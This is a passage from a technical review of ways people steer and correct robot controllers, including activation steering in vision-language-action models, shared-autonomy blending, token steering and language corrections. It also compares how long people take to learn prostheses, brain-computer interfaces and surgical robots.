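Eighty-two percent of participants agreed that they had control with ACORD, compared with 73% with shared autonomy and 30% with the menu. The difference between ACORD and the menu is convincing, but the evidence that participants felt more in control with ACORD than with shared autonomy is weak. Its Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, was only 2, which Sheidlower and colleagues call anecdotal. The factor for preferring ACORD to the menu was 17.

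Both live interfaces gave participants more control, but participants found them much more mentally demanding than the menu. Some also disliked having to look back and forth between the sliders and the robot. That is a small drawback when painting a heart, but it would matter more to someone who has to notice in time that a robot is failing.

People using either live interface covered more of the outline than the robot did on its fixed settings. Dragging the bristles across the paper shifted the robot's lines away from the outline, and people apparently covered more because they could compensate, which the fixed settings did not do. When the researchers corrected for the shift, the fixed styles traced the shapes most consistently. ACORD came second overall, although shared autonomy did better on the house outline.

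Participants also used the interfaces in ways nobody had planned. With shared autonomy, some painted polka dots by lifting the brush as far as they could, then releasing the joystick so the software brought the brush back down. With ACORD, people moved both sliders quickly to make distinct brush strokes. Counting sliders or styles would therefore understate how expressive these interfaces were.

Participants could practise with both live interfaces. Sheidlower and colleagues don't say how long the practice lasted, but each session took about 45 minutes in total, so people learned to use two sliders in that time. They were adjusting the style of a robot that could already do its task, which is easier than rescuing one that is about to fail. Designers also have to know beforehand what users will want to adjust. Sheidlower and colleagues note that related methods have learned up to 25 variables,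 but that so many could make a system harder to use and understand.

### Compact controls in newer robot models

More recent work has found or built small sets of internal controls in much larger robot controllers, but has hardly tested them with people. Capone, Falorsi and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Policy–Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation*, trained a simulated four-legged robot whose action is a weighted sum of simpler actions:

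action = Σ *G*ₖ*Y*ₖ(*s*)

Each *Y*ₖ(*s*) is an action that a small network proposes in state *s*, and the weights *G*ₖ determine how these actions are mixed. Changing the weights by hand altered the robot's direction and speed, even though training had rewarded only direction. Capone and colleagues call the weights a control interface, but they did not test whether users could steer with it.

In *Beyond Action Residuals*, Yu, Lei and colleagues (2026) compress a robot arm's representation of its situation into a few numbers, usually 8, 16 or 32. Small changes to those numbers alter a whole sequence of movements, however long it is. A reinforcement learning algorithm learned to make these changes in a few hours of practice on the real robot, which raised the average success rate on four tasks by 33.7 percentage points. Few people could operate even 8 unlabelled sliders while a robot was moving,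 so the results are evidence that a small set of controls can be powerful, but not that a person could use it.

*SOE* (2025), an earlier system with a similar bottleneck, does let people influence its actions. It picks out the numbers that carry the most information, varies them to generate actions and shows the user a selection to choose from. Users don't need to know what each number means, which should make them easier to train, but they can choose only from the actions shown. In *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering* (2026), a human operator steered a robot arm with keystrokes that software converted into the random noise from which the network generates its movements. The keys specify movements, though, so they are closer to a correction than to a control for speed or style.

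Other researchers have steered vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) describes activating units associated with words such as "up" and "slow" to change the height and speed of a robot arm. The technique grew out of similar work on language models.

Steering at a fixed strength caused more trouble for a simulated robot arm than it did for Li and colleagues' car. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026), the arm succeeded on 71% of its tasks without steering, but on as little as 1.8% with strong fixed steering. In one example, the arm was supposed to put a mug in a microwave, but steering raised it so far that it hit the top.

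Babu and colleagues then had a PID controller adjust the steering strength at each step, according to the gap between the arm's actual and desired height. Success stayed close to the unsteered rate. A controller trained with reinforcement learning did slightly better, with 74% success while steering height and 76% while steering speed. In principle a person could also reduce the strength in time, but they would need a control that varies in strength and would have to watch the whole movement. It seems better for the person to choose the target and software the strength, although Babu and colleagues tested this without human users.

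### Reading a variable and changing it

All of these methods depend on finding something inside the network that corresponds to speed, height or some other variable. The usual tool is a probe, a simple model trained to predict the variable from the network's internal values. A successful probe shows that those values contain information about the variable, but not that the network uses it.

Suppose a driving network computes its braking as 3*d* + 0·*h*, where *d* depends on the distance to the car ahead and *h* is a unit that copies the car's speed. A probe can read the speed from *h* perfectly, but setting *h* to any value leaves the braking unchanged because the network multiplies *h* by zero. The only way to find out whether the network uses *h* is to change it and see whether the braking changes. Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in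 Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, make the same point about networks that generate traffic scenarios, and follow their probes with tests that change internal values.

Like a probe, Policy Dissection's frequency matching can show that a unit's activity is correlated with a behavior, but not that the unit controls it. Li and colleagues found that the match between one unit and the car's speed improved during training as the success rate rose. Many things change during training, so this alone is weak evidence that the unit controlled the speed. The car also braked when people pressed the key, which is better evidence.

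Large robot models can contain information that they hardly use. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) could read the written instruction from the internal values of all five vision-language-action models they studied. Yet four of the five relied more on visual input than on the instruction whenever the scene made the goal clear. On one set of tasks, the model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 99% of the time with the correct instruction and 96% with none. On another set, where the scene left the goal unclear, removing the instruction cut success from 99% to 12%. A display that read the instruction from inside the model could therefore reassure the person watching even when the instruction was not affecting the robot's actions.

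*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) defines observability and controllability as separate properties, neither of which guarantees the other. A feature is observable at a layer if a single function can recover it from that layer's values for every input, and controllable if a single way of changing those values brings it into a target range for every input.

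Their method uses a probe to decide how much to change. The probe's reading is *r* = *W*ᵀ*x* + *b*, where *x* is the layer's values averaged over the input, and *W* and *b* come from training. If the reading is below a minimum *m*, the software adds

*u* = (*m* − *r*)*W*/‖*W*‖²

to the values. This is the smallest change that brings the reading up to exactly *m*. If the reading is already in range, the software changes nothing.

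The formula guarantees the probe's reading but not the robot's behaviour, so Buurmeijer and colleagues also tested their method on a real robot arm. The arm had to pick up a mug of coffee by the handle, because holding the rim put a finger in the coffee. It used the handle in 14% of attempts without steering, 46% with a reworded instruction and 74% with their method. In 13 of the 50 attempts with their method, it still took the rim.

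The researchers also tried the earlier method of activating units associated with particular words. This raised handle grasps on the mug to 38%, but it cut correct grasps from 28% to 3% when a simulated arm was supposed to pick up a wine bottle by its base. A unit's apparent meaning therefore does not reliably predict its effect. The researchers set all the targets in advance, so they did not test whether a person could choose them while the robot was working.

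Probing is still useful for deciding where to intervene. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) studied robot models that predict future images as well as actions. They measured how cleanly each model's internal values separated normal inputs from disturbed ones, such as noisy camera images. Steering worked better where the separation was cleaner. A fixed adjustment raised success with a noisy camera from 27% to 67% in a model with clear separation, but lowered success from 59% to 38% in one with little separation. An engineer could use this measurement to rule out some controls before trying them on a robot.

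Interventions can also mislead. Forcing a unit to an unusual value may produce behaviour that the network would never produce by itself. Cassie had only learned to move forward, so its backflip shows that three units together can cause a backflip but reveals little about what those units normally do. This limitation matters much more for explaining why the robot fell over than for making it do a backflip.

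It can also be unclear what an intervention has changed. Grant and colleagues recorded a model's internal values during one task and inserted them while it was looking at the scene for another. One model, π0.5, followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The values could have stood for a goal, such as picking up a particular block, or for a place on the table. In tests on a real robot, the researchers moved the block 10 to 15 centimetres, and the arm still went to the old position in all 50 attempts. It picked up the wrong block if there was one there and otherwise closed on nothing. An operator's key labelled "pick up the block" would therefore have sent the arm to a fixed place on the table, wherever the block was.

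## Experiments on steering by corrections and commands

Values inside a network are hard to interpret, so researchers have also tried steering with things people already understand, such as directions and sentences. People usually give a direction to correct the movement under way and a sentence to set a new goal. Most of the recent experiments with either method have used robot arms.

### Sharing control of each action

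Under shared autonomy, designers must decide what happens when the person's input and the network's choice differ. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let the person's choice stand unless it is much worse than the best one. Their network takes in the person's input along with the state of the world, and estimates the future reward *Q*(*a*) that would follow each action *a*. The software subtracts the value of the worst action to get *Q*′(*a*), and accepts any action for which

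*Q*′(*a*) ≥ (1 − α)*Q*′(*a*\*)

where *a*\* is the best action and α is a tolerance between 0 and 1. It then carries out the accepted action most similar to the person's. Suppose the best action scores 10 and the worst 0. With α = 0.6, the setting used in the study with people, any action scoring at least 4 goes ahead as the person asked.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The network wasn't given the flags' position, so it could infer the landing site only from the player's actions. Twelve people practised for 20 episodes, then played 30 with the network's help and 30 without. All 12 landed successfully more often and crashed less often with help. The assisted players also landed successfully more often than the network did alone, but crashed more often. The network could usually prevent crashes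 but needed the players' actions to locate the landing site, and those actions also introduced some mistakes.

Newer robot controllers can already do many tasks, so a person may only need to correct them now and then. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, blend keyboard or gamepad input with the movements of π0.5, a vision-language-action model:

action = α × (network's movement) + (1 − α) × (person's movement)

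While the person gives no input, α is 1. When the person does give input, α falls to 0 under a takeover rule and to 0.5 under equal blending. A third rule sets it from the angle θ between the two movements:

α = 1/(1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

When the person's and the network's movements point the same way, the network gets 99.8% of the weight. When they are at right angles, each gets half, and when they are opposite, the person gets 99.8%.

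The researchers tried all three rules on ten simulated tasks in which the objects or the instruction differed from those in training.

| | Success rate | Steps with human input | Mean completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 15.0% | none | 30.7 s |
| Takeover | 93.2% | 11.7% | 13.2 s |
| Equal blending | 92.6% | 10.8% | 11.1 s |
| Blending by agreement | 97.4% | 30.0% | 13.0 s |
| Person alone | 98.8% | 100% | 46.0 s |

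A single operator produced all the human results in this table, using a keyboard for two of the rules and a gamepad for the third, so the differences between the rules mean little. But the jump from 15% to over 90% is much too large to dismiss. The network seems to have been able to grasp and carry things but often went to the wrong place, which a few corrections could fix.

The savings were smaller on a real arm than in simulation. Average success on three tasks rose from 27% to 93% with equal blending and 98% with blending by agreement, but the operator still gave 50% to 70% as much input as under manual control. On two of the three tasks, shared control was not significantly faster than manual control. Zhou and colleagues point out that the operator could judge depth directly in the real world but not on a screen, so the simulation probably made manual control look worse than it is.

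Steering also helps less when the controller is already good. On another set of simulated tasks, π0.5 completed 63% of five-task chains without steering and 77% with blending by agreement, a difference of four chains out of 30. Two earlier steering methods lowered its success. When a controller is mostly right, a badly aimed correction is more likely to spoil a good movement than to fix a bad one.

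### Replacing the first few tokens

Blending happens after the network has chosen its movement, so the network can't adapt that movement to the person's input. Token Steering, the method used for the six direction keys in Chan and Kao's experiments, intervenes while the network is still choosing the movement. It works with π0-FAST, a model that generates a movement as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text.

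1. The person presses a key, and the software turns it into a velocity for the robot's gripper.
2. The software works out the joint velocities that would produce this movement and copies them across the ten steps of an action chunk.
3. A discrete cosine transform rewrites each joint's movement as a sum of waves, from slow to fast.
4. The software compresses the result into tokens, with the slow waves first.
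5. These tokens replace the first few that the model would have produced. The model generates the rest, taking account of the new beginning, the camera images and the instruction.

The order of the tokens explains why replacing only a few of them can work. If *A*ₜ is a joint's velocity at step *t* of a chunk with *H* steps, the strength of wave *k* is

*Â*ₖ = Σ *A*ₜ cos(π(*t* + ½)*k*/*H*)

For *k* = 0 the cosine is always 1, so *Â*₀ is the sum of the velocities, which gives the overall movement. A constant velocity contributes nothing to the other waves, because their positive and negative terms cancel. All the information in the keypress is therefore at the start of the sequence, and the model can fill in details such as slowing down before contact.

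To find out how many tokens to replace, Chan and Kao put four blocks around a bowl and told the robot to pick up "the block" without saying which. They then injected tokens for one second in the direction of one block.

| Tokens replaced | Robot moved the intended block | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 6 | 94% | 0.56 |

Path efficiency is the straight-line distance to the block divided by the distance the gripper actually travelled, averaged over successful trials. Replacing one token had little effect, and the robot picked the intended block at a rate close to the 25% expected by chance. Replacing two was enough to steer it to the intended block. Replacing more left the model less room to refine the movement, and the arm began to overshoot. When the two replaced tokens came later in the sequence, the robot still put a block in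 the bowl but was less likely to choose the intended one.

Steering with the keys also worked on tasks where instructions had failed. With four blocks of two colours and two shapes on the table, the model never picked up the green cube or the long blue block when instructed to. With steering, it succeeded every time on both, and fewer than a quarter of the tokens came from the keys.

Seven people then used the keys on two household tasks, with up to three practice trials before each. The first was to put a toy banana in a drawer and close it. With steering, the robot's success rate rose from 10.0% to 72.5%, and the median time for a successful attempt fell from 74 to 42 seconds.

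The second task was to swap two sponges between plates, using a third plate as a temporary spot. The model has no memory of what it has already done, so the person had to keep track of the moves. The reported success rate, which gives a third of the credit for each of the three moves, rose from 16.7% when the robot worked alone to 93.8% with a person's help. People therefore got the robot through about 2.8 of the three moves on average, but the share of attempts that ended in a full swap may differ from 93.8%. The robot never completed a full swap alone.

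These gains are large, but it is unclear how much the model contributed. Chan and Kao think driving the arm with the keys alone would have slammed the drawer, but they did not report testing this. A comparison with manual control would have shown whether Token Steering makes people better at the task or mainly lets them do it with fewer controls.

With six keys, a person can't turn the gripper, open it or change its speed. The researchers set the speed and the number of tokens in advance, and had to change both for the household tasks, which needed short bursts of steering. Generating tokens one at a time is also slow, so they suggest other kinds of model for tasks that need quick reactions.

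### Drawing where the robot should go

A direction key doesn't specify where the robot should stop. *RoboPrompt* lets people mark a target on the camera image, draw a path or give a rough direction. None of these fully describes a movement. For example, a line on a flat image has no depth, timing or gripper angle.

A separate network fills in the missing details and produces a draft movement. The researchers trained it on 500 recordings of the robot moving around. They worked out the point, line or direction that would have described each stretch of movement, and the network learned to recover the movement from that description.

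The robot's main controller then refines the draft. It belongs to a family of networks that generate movements by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. The software mixes the draft with noise ε,

*z* = (1 − γ) × draft + γε

and the controller removes the noise. At γ = 0 the robot follows the draft exactly, and at γ = 1 nothing of the draft remains. The software raises γ with each new chunk of movement, so the drawing dominates at first and the controller gradually takes over. In practice, even a few noise-removal steps pulled the movement strongly towards what the controller would have done anyway. The researchers therefore replaced some of the random noise with noise calculated from the draft itself, which made the handover smoother.

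The test used a robot that could put bread in a pot or in either side of a toaster. The training recordings used the same instruction for all three, so a person could not use words to tell the robot which to choose. In at least 97% of interventions, the robot moved as asked in the directions the person specified. Average task progress was lower, since the robot could follow a correction and still drop the bread. Steering raised this average from 46–60% to 52–90%, depending on the controller and the target.

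After a five-minute introduction, six first-time users made five attempts each. They made about as much progress as experienced users but intervened more often. Experienced users could anticipate and prevent failures, which suggests that people learn how to draw corrections before they learn when to make them. The drawings guide only the gripper's position and angle, so they can't control the fingers of a robot hand.

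### Correcting the person instead

In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a network corrects the person, rather than the other way around. The person moves a second arm by hand, the robot copies it, and the network, called a residual copilot, adds small corrections to the position, angle and grip the person commands.

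Training the copilot with real people would take too long, so the researchers built a simulated operator from less than five minutes of recorded human commands. At each step, it finds the recorded commands most similar to the current one, picks one and replays the commands that followed, with random errors added. The copilot then learned in simulation by reinforcement learning, with a reward for completing the task.

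Sixteen people tried the copilot on assembly tasks with less than a millimetre of clearance. Twelve novices fitted gears and pegs, and four experienced operators threaded a nut onto a bolt. After a five-minute warm-up, they alternated between using the copilot and working without it. The copilot raised success rates on all three tasks, by up to 30% for the nut, and people reported a lower workload. All 16 were male students aged 20 to 30, so the results may not carry over to other operators.

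How much a copilot helps depends on the operator's skill, and its corrections can get in a skilled operator's way. In simulation, the clumsy operator, which was built from recordings, got 16% of the way through threading the nut without help and 81% with it. But a near-expert simulated operator fell from 99% to 93% on the peg task with the copilot.

This interface lets people specify movements more fully than keys or drawings do, but they have to drive the arm the whole time. The copilot has also learned to produce only one result, so it would presumably hinder someone who wanted to unscrew the nut. Another weakness, which Sha and colleagues note, is that their method assumes people behave the same way with help as without it. Operators may change how they move once they know the copilot will correct their movements.

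### Corrections the controller never learned

A correction matters most when the controller is in a situation it never learned to handle, but the controller's own estimates may then block the correction. In Reddy and colleagues' scheme, the software uses the network's estimates to determine which actions are acceptable. If the network wrongly gives the person's action a low score, the software replaces that action however often the person repeats it.

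With equal blending, the arm stays still if the person pushes left and the network pushes right equally hard. Takeover and blending by agreement avoid this by giving the person all or nearly all of the control. However, the gripper in Zhou and colleagues' system closes if either the person or the network commands it to. A person can therefore make the robot grip something but can't make it let go while the network is commanding it to close.

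Token Steering might disrupt everything the model generates because it puts unfamiliar tokens at the start. Chan and Kao tested this in 80 trials and found that the model's choices narrowed for the next token, then became varied again. But the trials only involved steering an arm as it picked up blocks, a task it had already learned. The results are therefore good evidence that keys can select among learned behaviours, but weak evidence that they can produce new ones.

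*RoboPrompt* allows more, because a separate network writes the draft and can include movements that the main controller wouldn't produce. With steering, a robot pushed a ball across an uneven platform whose layout was not in its training data. In situations the main controller wasn't trained on, though, the person depends on the drafting network, which also has limits.

In *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy*, Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2024) trained a network on simulated movements with no obstacles, then tested it in an unfamiliar situation by having people use it to fetch a cup of cereal from under a shelf. The network directed the robot to lift the cup straight up, into the shelf. The researchers' software compares the direction of the person's input with the movement the network chooses in response. If the two are within 60 degrees of each other, the robot carries out the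 network's movement. Otherwise it pauses briefly, and if the person keeps giving the same input, it follows that input.

The pause warns people that they are about to override the network, and they can easily confirm that they mean to by persisting. The pause also takes time, which would matter for a car.

The network also retrained on the person's corrections after each attempt, so that people didn't have to keep steering the robot around the same shelf. Ten novices took an average of 92.1 seconds to pour the cereal on their first attempt and 47.9 seconds on their fourth. Some of that improvement came from practice, but ten others who used a version that didn't learn were significantly slower on their fourth attempt than the first group.

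### Changing the instruction halfway

Language avoids some of these problems, because a person can ask for a different task without describing any movements. This works only if the controller responds to new instructions after it has started moving. In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) measure this by starting a robot on one task, replacing the instruction partway through and recording whether it completes the new task. They run each combination of switching point and new task ten times and average the results. With ten tasks, 20 switching points in each and nine other tasks to switch to, that means 10 × 20 × 9 × 10, or 18,000 runs.

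In simulation, three vision-language-action models each succeeded more than 90% of the time when they had one instruction from start to finish. When the instruction changed partway through a task, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 25% of the time, MolmoACT 30% and π0.5 40%. Changes worked best early in a task and much less well later. This is bad for oversight, since people often notice that a robot is doing the wrong thing only after it has been doing so for a while.

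Chen and colleagues blame the training data. Each demonstration has a single instruction, so once the arm is moving towards the oven, the camera picture is enough to predict the arm's next movement. The network can therefore do well in training while making little use of the instruction. This fits Grant and colleagues' finding that OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well without an instruction when the scene made the goal clear.

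A low score doesn't reveal whether the robot failed to respond or responded and then failed at the new task, perhaps because it was still holding something. A second measure helps to separate these. For a state *s*, it is the conditional mutual information between the actions *A* and the instruction *L*:

*I*(*A*; *L* | *s*) = *H*(*A* | *s*) − *H*(*A* | *s*, *L*)

*H* is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the action is. If every instruction leads to the same spread of actions, knowing the instruction doesn't help predict the action, so the difference is zero and a new instruction can't work. A high value shows that the words change the movement, but the change may be wrong. Across different models and training methods, the measure correlated with success after a switch (correlation 0.74).

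Calculating it doesn't require running the robot through whole tasks, so an oversight interface might be able to warn people when a new instruction is unlikely to work. Chen and colleagues suggest similar future work, in which the robot would use such a signal to decide when to ask the user a question.

They also trained π0.5 on artificial transitions from one task to another, which raised its success rate after a switch by about ten percentage points in simulation. On a real robot, they report 73% success after a switch, compared with 33% for a version trained only on ordinary demonstrations. The averages for the five switches they list individually are higher, at 84% and 40%, but success roughly doubled in both cases.

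### Typing what matters

Language can also explain what was wrong with a movement. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that turns typed corrections into changes in what a robot pays attention to. The robot chooses the path τ with the highest reward

*R*(τ) = θ · Φ(τ)

where Φ is a list of features, such as distance from a laptop, and θ gives the weight of each. Suppose someone types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model adds a feature for distance from the laptop, widens it to cover all electronic devices and removes an irrelevant feature about a bowl. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. It can go on to avoid a phone that wasn't on the table when the person typed the correction, which no direction key could have asked for.

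Twelve people tried FLEX and two simpler systems, typing five corrections in a row for each. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both for understanding what they meant. However, they corrected a simulated robot between runs, and the researchers showed them the desired path next to the robot's. They didn't have to notice a problem as it happened or fix it in time, so the study is evidence more about teaching a robot preferences than about steering it as it moves.

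FLEX also does not account for degree. If the robot already keeps away from the laptop, telling it to stay "even further" away does not change the weight. The system relies on the language model's common sense, so it handles unusual personal preferences poorly. The researchers also expect words to work less well for fast-moving tasks or soft objects, where the important features are harder to describe.

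### Words or movements

Even a fast typist needs about three seconds to enter the sentence about the laptop. In that time, an arm moving at 0.2 metres a second, the top speed Zhou and colleagues allowed their operators, travels 60 centimetres. Speaking would be quicker than typing, but the robot would still need time to respond to the new instruction.

These studies give little support to the usual argument for language, which is that people already know it but have to learn a set of controls. People using FLEX had a ten-minute tutorial, partly because they had to learn the rest of the interface. *RoboPrompt*'s first-time users had five minutes, and Zhou and colleagues' two operators needed no training, although one had never operated a robot before. The tasks differed and the researchers chose the practice times, so this doesn't show that keys are easier to learn than language. But it does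 suggest that simple movement controls are easy enough to learn that training isn't a strong reason to avoid them.

The better argument for language is that one sentence can cover situations that haven't come up yet, so the person doesn't have to keep steering. Movement input is better for an error that is about to do damage, because it is quick and its meaning doesn't depend on how the network interprets a phrase. None of these studies had the same people correct the same robot both ways, so it is unclear where one becomes better than the other. But if a robot can fail to follow a new instruction halfway through a task, the operator also needs a way to move or stop it directly.

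## Studies of how much practice people need

Many of the people who steered robot arms by corrections and commands had ten minutes of practice or less. Tests that short can show whether a beginner can use an interface, but not how good someone would be after months of daily use. Researchers have studied much longer periods of practice with artificial limbs, brain–computer interfaces and robot-assisted surgery. Most of these machines follow the person's commands and have no policy of their own, so the studies are about learning to operate a machine, which is only part of learning to oversee one.

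### Ninety minutes with a robot avatar

In *Integrating Open-World Shared Control in Immersive Avatars* (2024), Naughton, Nam and colleagues trained 19 students for about 90 minutes each to use TRINA, a robot that a person operates with a virtual reality headset and a handheld controller. The robot's head follows the person's head, and its arm follows the controller. The students learned the controls and how to recover from faults, did the three test tasks with their own hands, and then practised with the robot on two other tasks while a researcher coached them.

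The test tasks were unscrewing a jar lid, writing "IML" on a whiteboard and pushing a plug into a socket, with five minutes for each. When the students controlled the arm directly, their average success rate was 42.7%, counting partial credit for the writing. It rose to 68.5% when they could also use a menu of assistive actions, such as lining the gripper up with the lid or locking its rotation. In a third version, a network trained on expert demonstrations cut the menu to the four most likely actions. The average success rate was then 75.8%, but the difference between the two menus was not statistically significant.

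Ninety minutes of training was not nearly enough for people to do three everyday tasks reliably by direct control. The menus helped, but the students' coached practice was with the menus, which may have left them better prepared to use them. Naughton and colleagues did not track performance during training, so we can't tell whether another 90 minutes would have closed the gap.

### Where practice lasted longer

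A learning curve plots performance against practice, and it usually rises steeply before flattening towards a plateau. *Creating a standardized, quantitative training protocol for upper limb bypass prostheses* fits such a curve to the scores of people using a bypass prosthesis, an artificial hand that someone with intact arms can wear. Participants reached 90% of the estimated plateau in three sessions and improved little after that.

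Other prosthesis users have improved much less. In *User training for machine learning controlled upper limb prostheses*, people played a computer game to learn to control a prosthetic hand whose software classifies their muscle signals. Training led to no consistent improvement in the signals or in tests of hand function. The researchers thought the training had been too short, and pointed to an earlier study whose participants trained for at least four hours, used the hand at home for a month and improved. The game players also seemed to do better with their own conventional prostheses, but they had used those for years. Any new interface has this disadvantage when researchers compare it with one people already know.

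How much practice appears to help also depends on what is measured. *Transfer of mode switching performance* reports on people who practised the muscle signal for switching between a prosthesis's modes. The signal itself barely changed, but the training carried over to using the prosthesis.

Brain–computer interfaces take longer to learn. In *The Cybathlon BCI race*, Perdikis, Tonin and colleagues (2018) trained two people with tetraplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs) to race a video game character by imagining hand and foot movements. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity, and software decoded it into commands. Over several months, one pilot's command accuracy rose from 54% to 94% and the other's from 82% to 97%. Their average race times fell from 139 to 117 seconds and from 146 to 118. Perfect control would have taken 54 seconds, so the accuracy figures overstate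 how close the pilots came to mastery.

The researchers recalibrated the decoder only twice for each pilot. The pilots' brain signals for different commands also became easier to tell apart, which is good evidence that the pilots had learned, not just the software. But the study had no control group, and the researchers refined how the commands worked in the game, so practice may not explain all of the improvement. Korik, McCreadie and colleagues (2022), in *Competing at the Cybathlon championship for people with disabilities*, followed another pilot, who trained on and off for ten years.

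Studies of surgeons report the largest amounts of practice. *Learning Curves in Robotic Urological Oncological Surgery*, a 2025 review, reports that the time surgeons need for a robot-assisted prostate removal drops noticeably after 100 operations and stabilises between 200 and 400. *Evaluation of the learning curve in robot‐assisted knee arthroplasty* reports that knee surgery takes far fewer operations to learn, though inexperienced surgeons needed up to 50.

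| Study | People | Practice | Performance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naughton and colleagues, robot avatar | 19 students | About 90 minutes | Learning curve not measured |
| *Creating a standardized, quantitative training protocol for upper limb bypass prostheses* | People with intact arms | Three sessions to reach 90% of the plateau | Levelling off |
| *User training for machine learning controlled upper limb prostheses* | Experienced users of conventional prostheses | Well under four hours | No consistent improvement |
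| Perdikis and colleagues, brain-controlled race | Two pilots | 182 and 57 races over several months | Better than at the start, with an improving trend across all races |
| Korik and colleagues, brain-controlled race | One pilot with earlier training | 20 sessions in 2019 and 25 in 2020 | Improved, then got worse near each competition |
| *Learning Curves in Robotic Urological Oncological Surgery* | Surgeons | 200 to 400 prostate operations | Operating time stable |
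| *Evaluation of the learning curve in robot‐assisted knee arthroplasty* | Surgeons, mostly experienced | About 20 knee operations on average, ranging from 3 to 53 | Proficient |

A surgeon's complication rate may keep falling after their operating times have stopped improving. *Systematic review of learning curves in robot‐assisted surgery* found eight studies that reported whether surgeons had got past the learning curve for complications. In five of them, at least one surgeon had not, and most of those five covered between 132 and 404 patients.

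Part of the difficulty is that a change in the rate of a rare harm is hard to detect. If a surgeon has ten complications in the first 100 patients and five in the next 100, the rate has halved, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Similarly, someone overseeing a controller that seldom fails would stop getting faster at routine corrections long before anyone could tell whether they had become good at preventing accidents.

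### Making the machine learn the person

If people need months to learn a machine's commands, the machine could instead adapt to each person's input. Three related systems do this by adjusting how they map that input to the machine's actions. Researchers tested each system with 12 people.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *ASHA*, had people control a simulated robot arm with their eyes. A webcam recorded the person's face, and an existing eye-tracking network turned each image into 128 numbers. The arm needed seven joint forces at every step. Learning that whole mapping from scratch failed completely in simulation, so ASHA learns it in two parts:

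1. Before anyone uses it, the arm practises alone and learns a policy that takes three numbers specifying what to do, such as flipping a particular switch.
2. The person looks at the screen, and a second network, the encoder, converts their gaze into those three numbers.
3. When the attempt ends, the person presses a button to indicate success or failure.
4. After a success, the software knows what the person wanted. It works out what the policy would ideally have done at each step, and adjusts the encoder so that the same gaze would produce those movements.
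5. It also relabels the failed attempts just before the success, on the assumption that the person was trying to do the same thing.

The last step makes good use of scarce feedback. Without it, success at flipping switches in simulation fell from 83% to 54%.

In the study with people, each participant had ten practice attempts of about 13 seconds, then made 50 attempts (about 11 minutes) with a fixed mapping and 50 with ASHA. The arm flipped the right switch on the first try 41% of the time with the fixed mapping and 52% with ASHA. For reaching a bottle on a shelf, the figures were 65% and 74%. Both improvements were statistically significant, but the arm is still far from usable, since even with ASHA it failed to flip the right switch on nearly half of first tries.

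ASHA's designers have to know roughly what tasks people will want. *Bootstrapping Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) removes that requirement with ORBIT, which starts from recordings of someone using an older interface. In the test, people moved a dot through a set of rooms with their gaze. The older interface moved the dot up, down, left or right according to where they looked.

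ORBIT estimates the advantage *A* of each recorded action, which is how much better it was than the average action in that situation, given what the person turned out to want. It then trains a network to copy the recorded actions, giving each one a weight of

*e*^(β*A*)

The dot task uses β = 1/3, so an action with an advantage of 3 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with an advantage of 0. The network therefore copies useful actions more than mistakes, and it keeps learning after a new person starts using it.

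Users began to perform better with ORBIT than with the fixed interface after 100 attempts, or about 30 minutes. But they made 200 attempts with ORBIT and only 100 with the fixed interface. Gao and colleagues point out that users can improve even when the interface is fixed, so some of ORBIT's lead may come from the extra practice.

The third method needs neither recordings nor a feedback button. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, score an interface by the mutual information between the person's command *x* and the change it causes, from state *s* to state *s*′:

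*I*(*x*; (*s*, *s*′)) = *H*(*x*) − *H*(*x* | *s*, *s*′)

*H* is entropy, as it is in the measure of whether a new instruction changes a robot's movement. The score is high when people use a variety of commands and each has a recognisable effect. Suppose someone uses four commands equally often, so that *H*(*x*) is 2 bits. If each command causes a different movement, the score is 2 bits. If two of the commands cause one movement and the other two cause another, seeing the movement leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the command, so the score is 1 bit.

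The score is based on the idea that people give more erratic commands when an interface confuses them, but it captures this only loosely. On a scrambled keyboard, each letter that appears still reveals exactly which key the person pressed, so *H*(*x* | *s*, *s*′) is zero, as on an ordinary keyboard. In data from earlier experiments, the score predicted performance in four of five settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.43. For the Lunar Lander game with shared autonomy, the correlation initially had the wrong sign because the software prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands. To correct this, Reddy and colleagues had to measure a command's effect at the end of the game instead of one step later.

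Twelve participants used a mouse whose direction the software had rotated by a hidden angle. The software kept each angle for ten attempts, scored it and chose another. In under 30 minutes it usually settled on either no rotation or a half turn, which people found easy to reverse in their heads. They reached targets faster than with random angles. The test was modest, since the software had only one number to learn and nobody compared the result with an ordinary mouse.

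In all three studies, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the system had improved and that they had improved at using it.

| | System improved: adaptive | System improved: comparison | I improved: adaptive | I improved: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASHA, switches | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| ASHA, bottles | 4.9 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| ORBIT | 6.17 | 2.50 | 5.50 | 4.92 |
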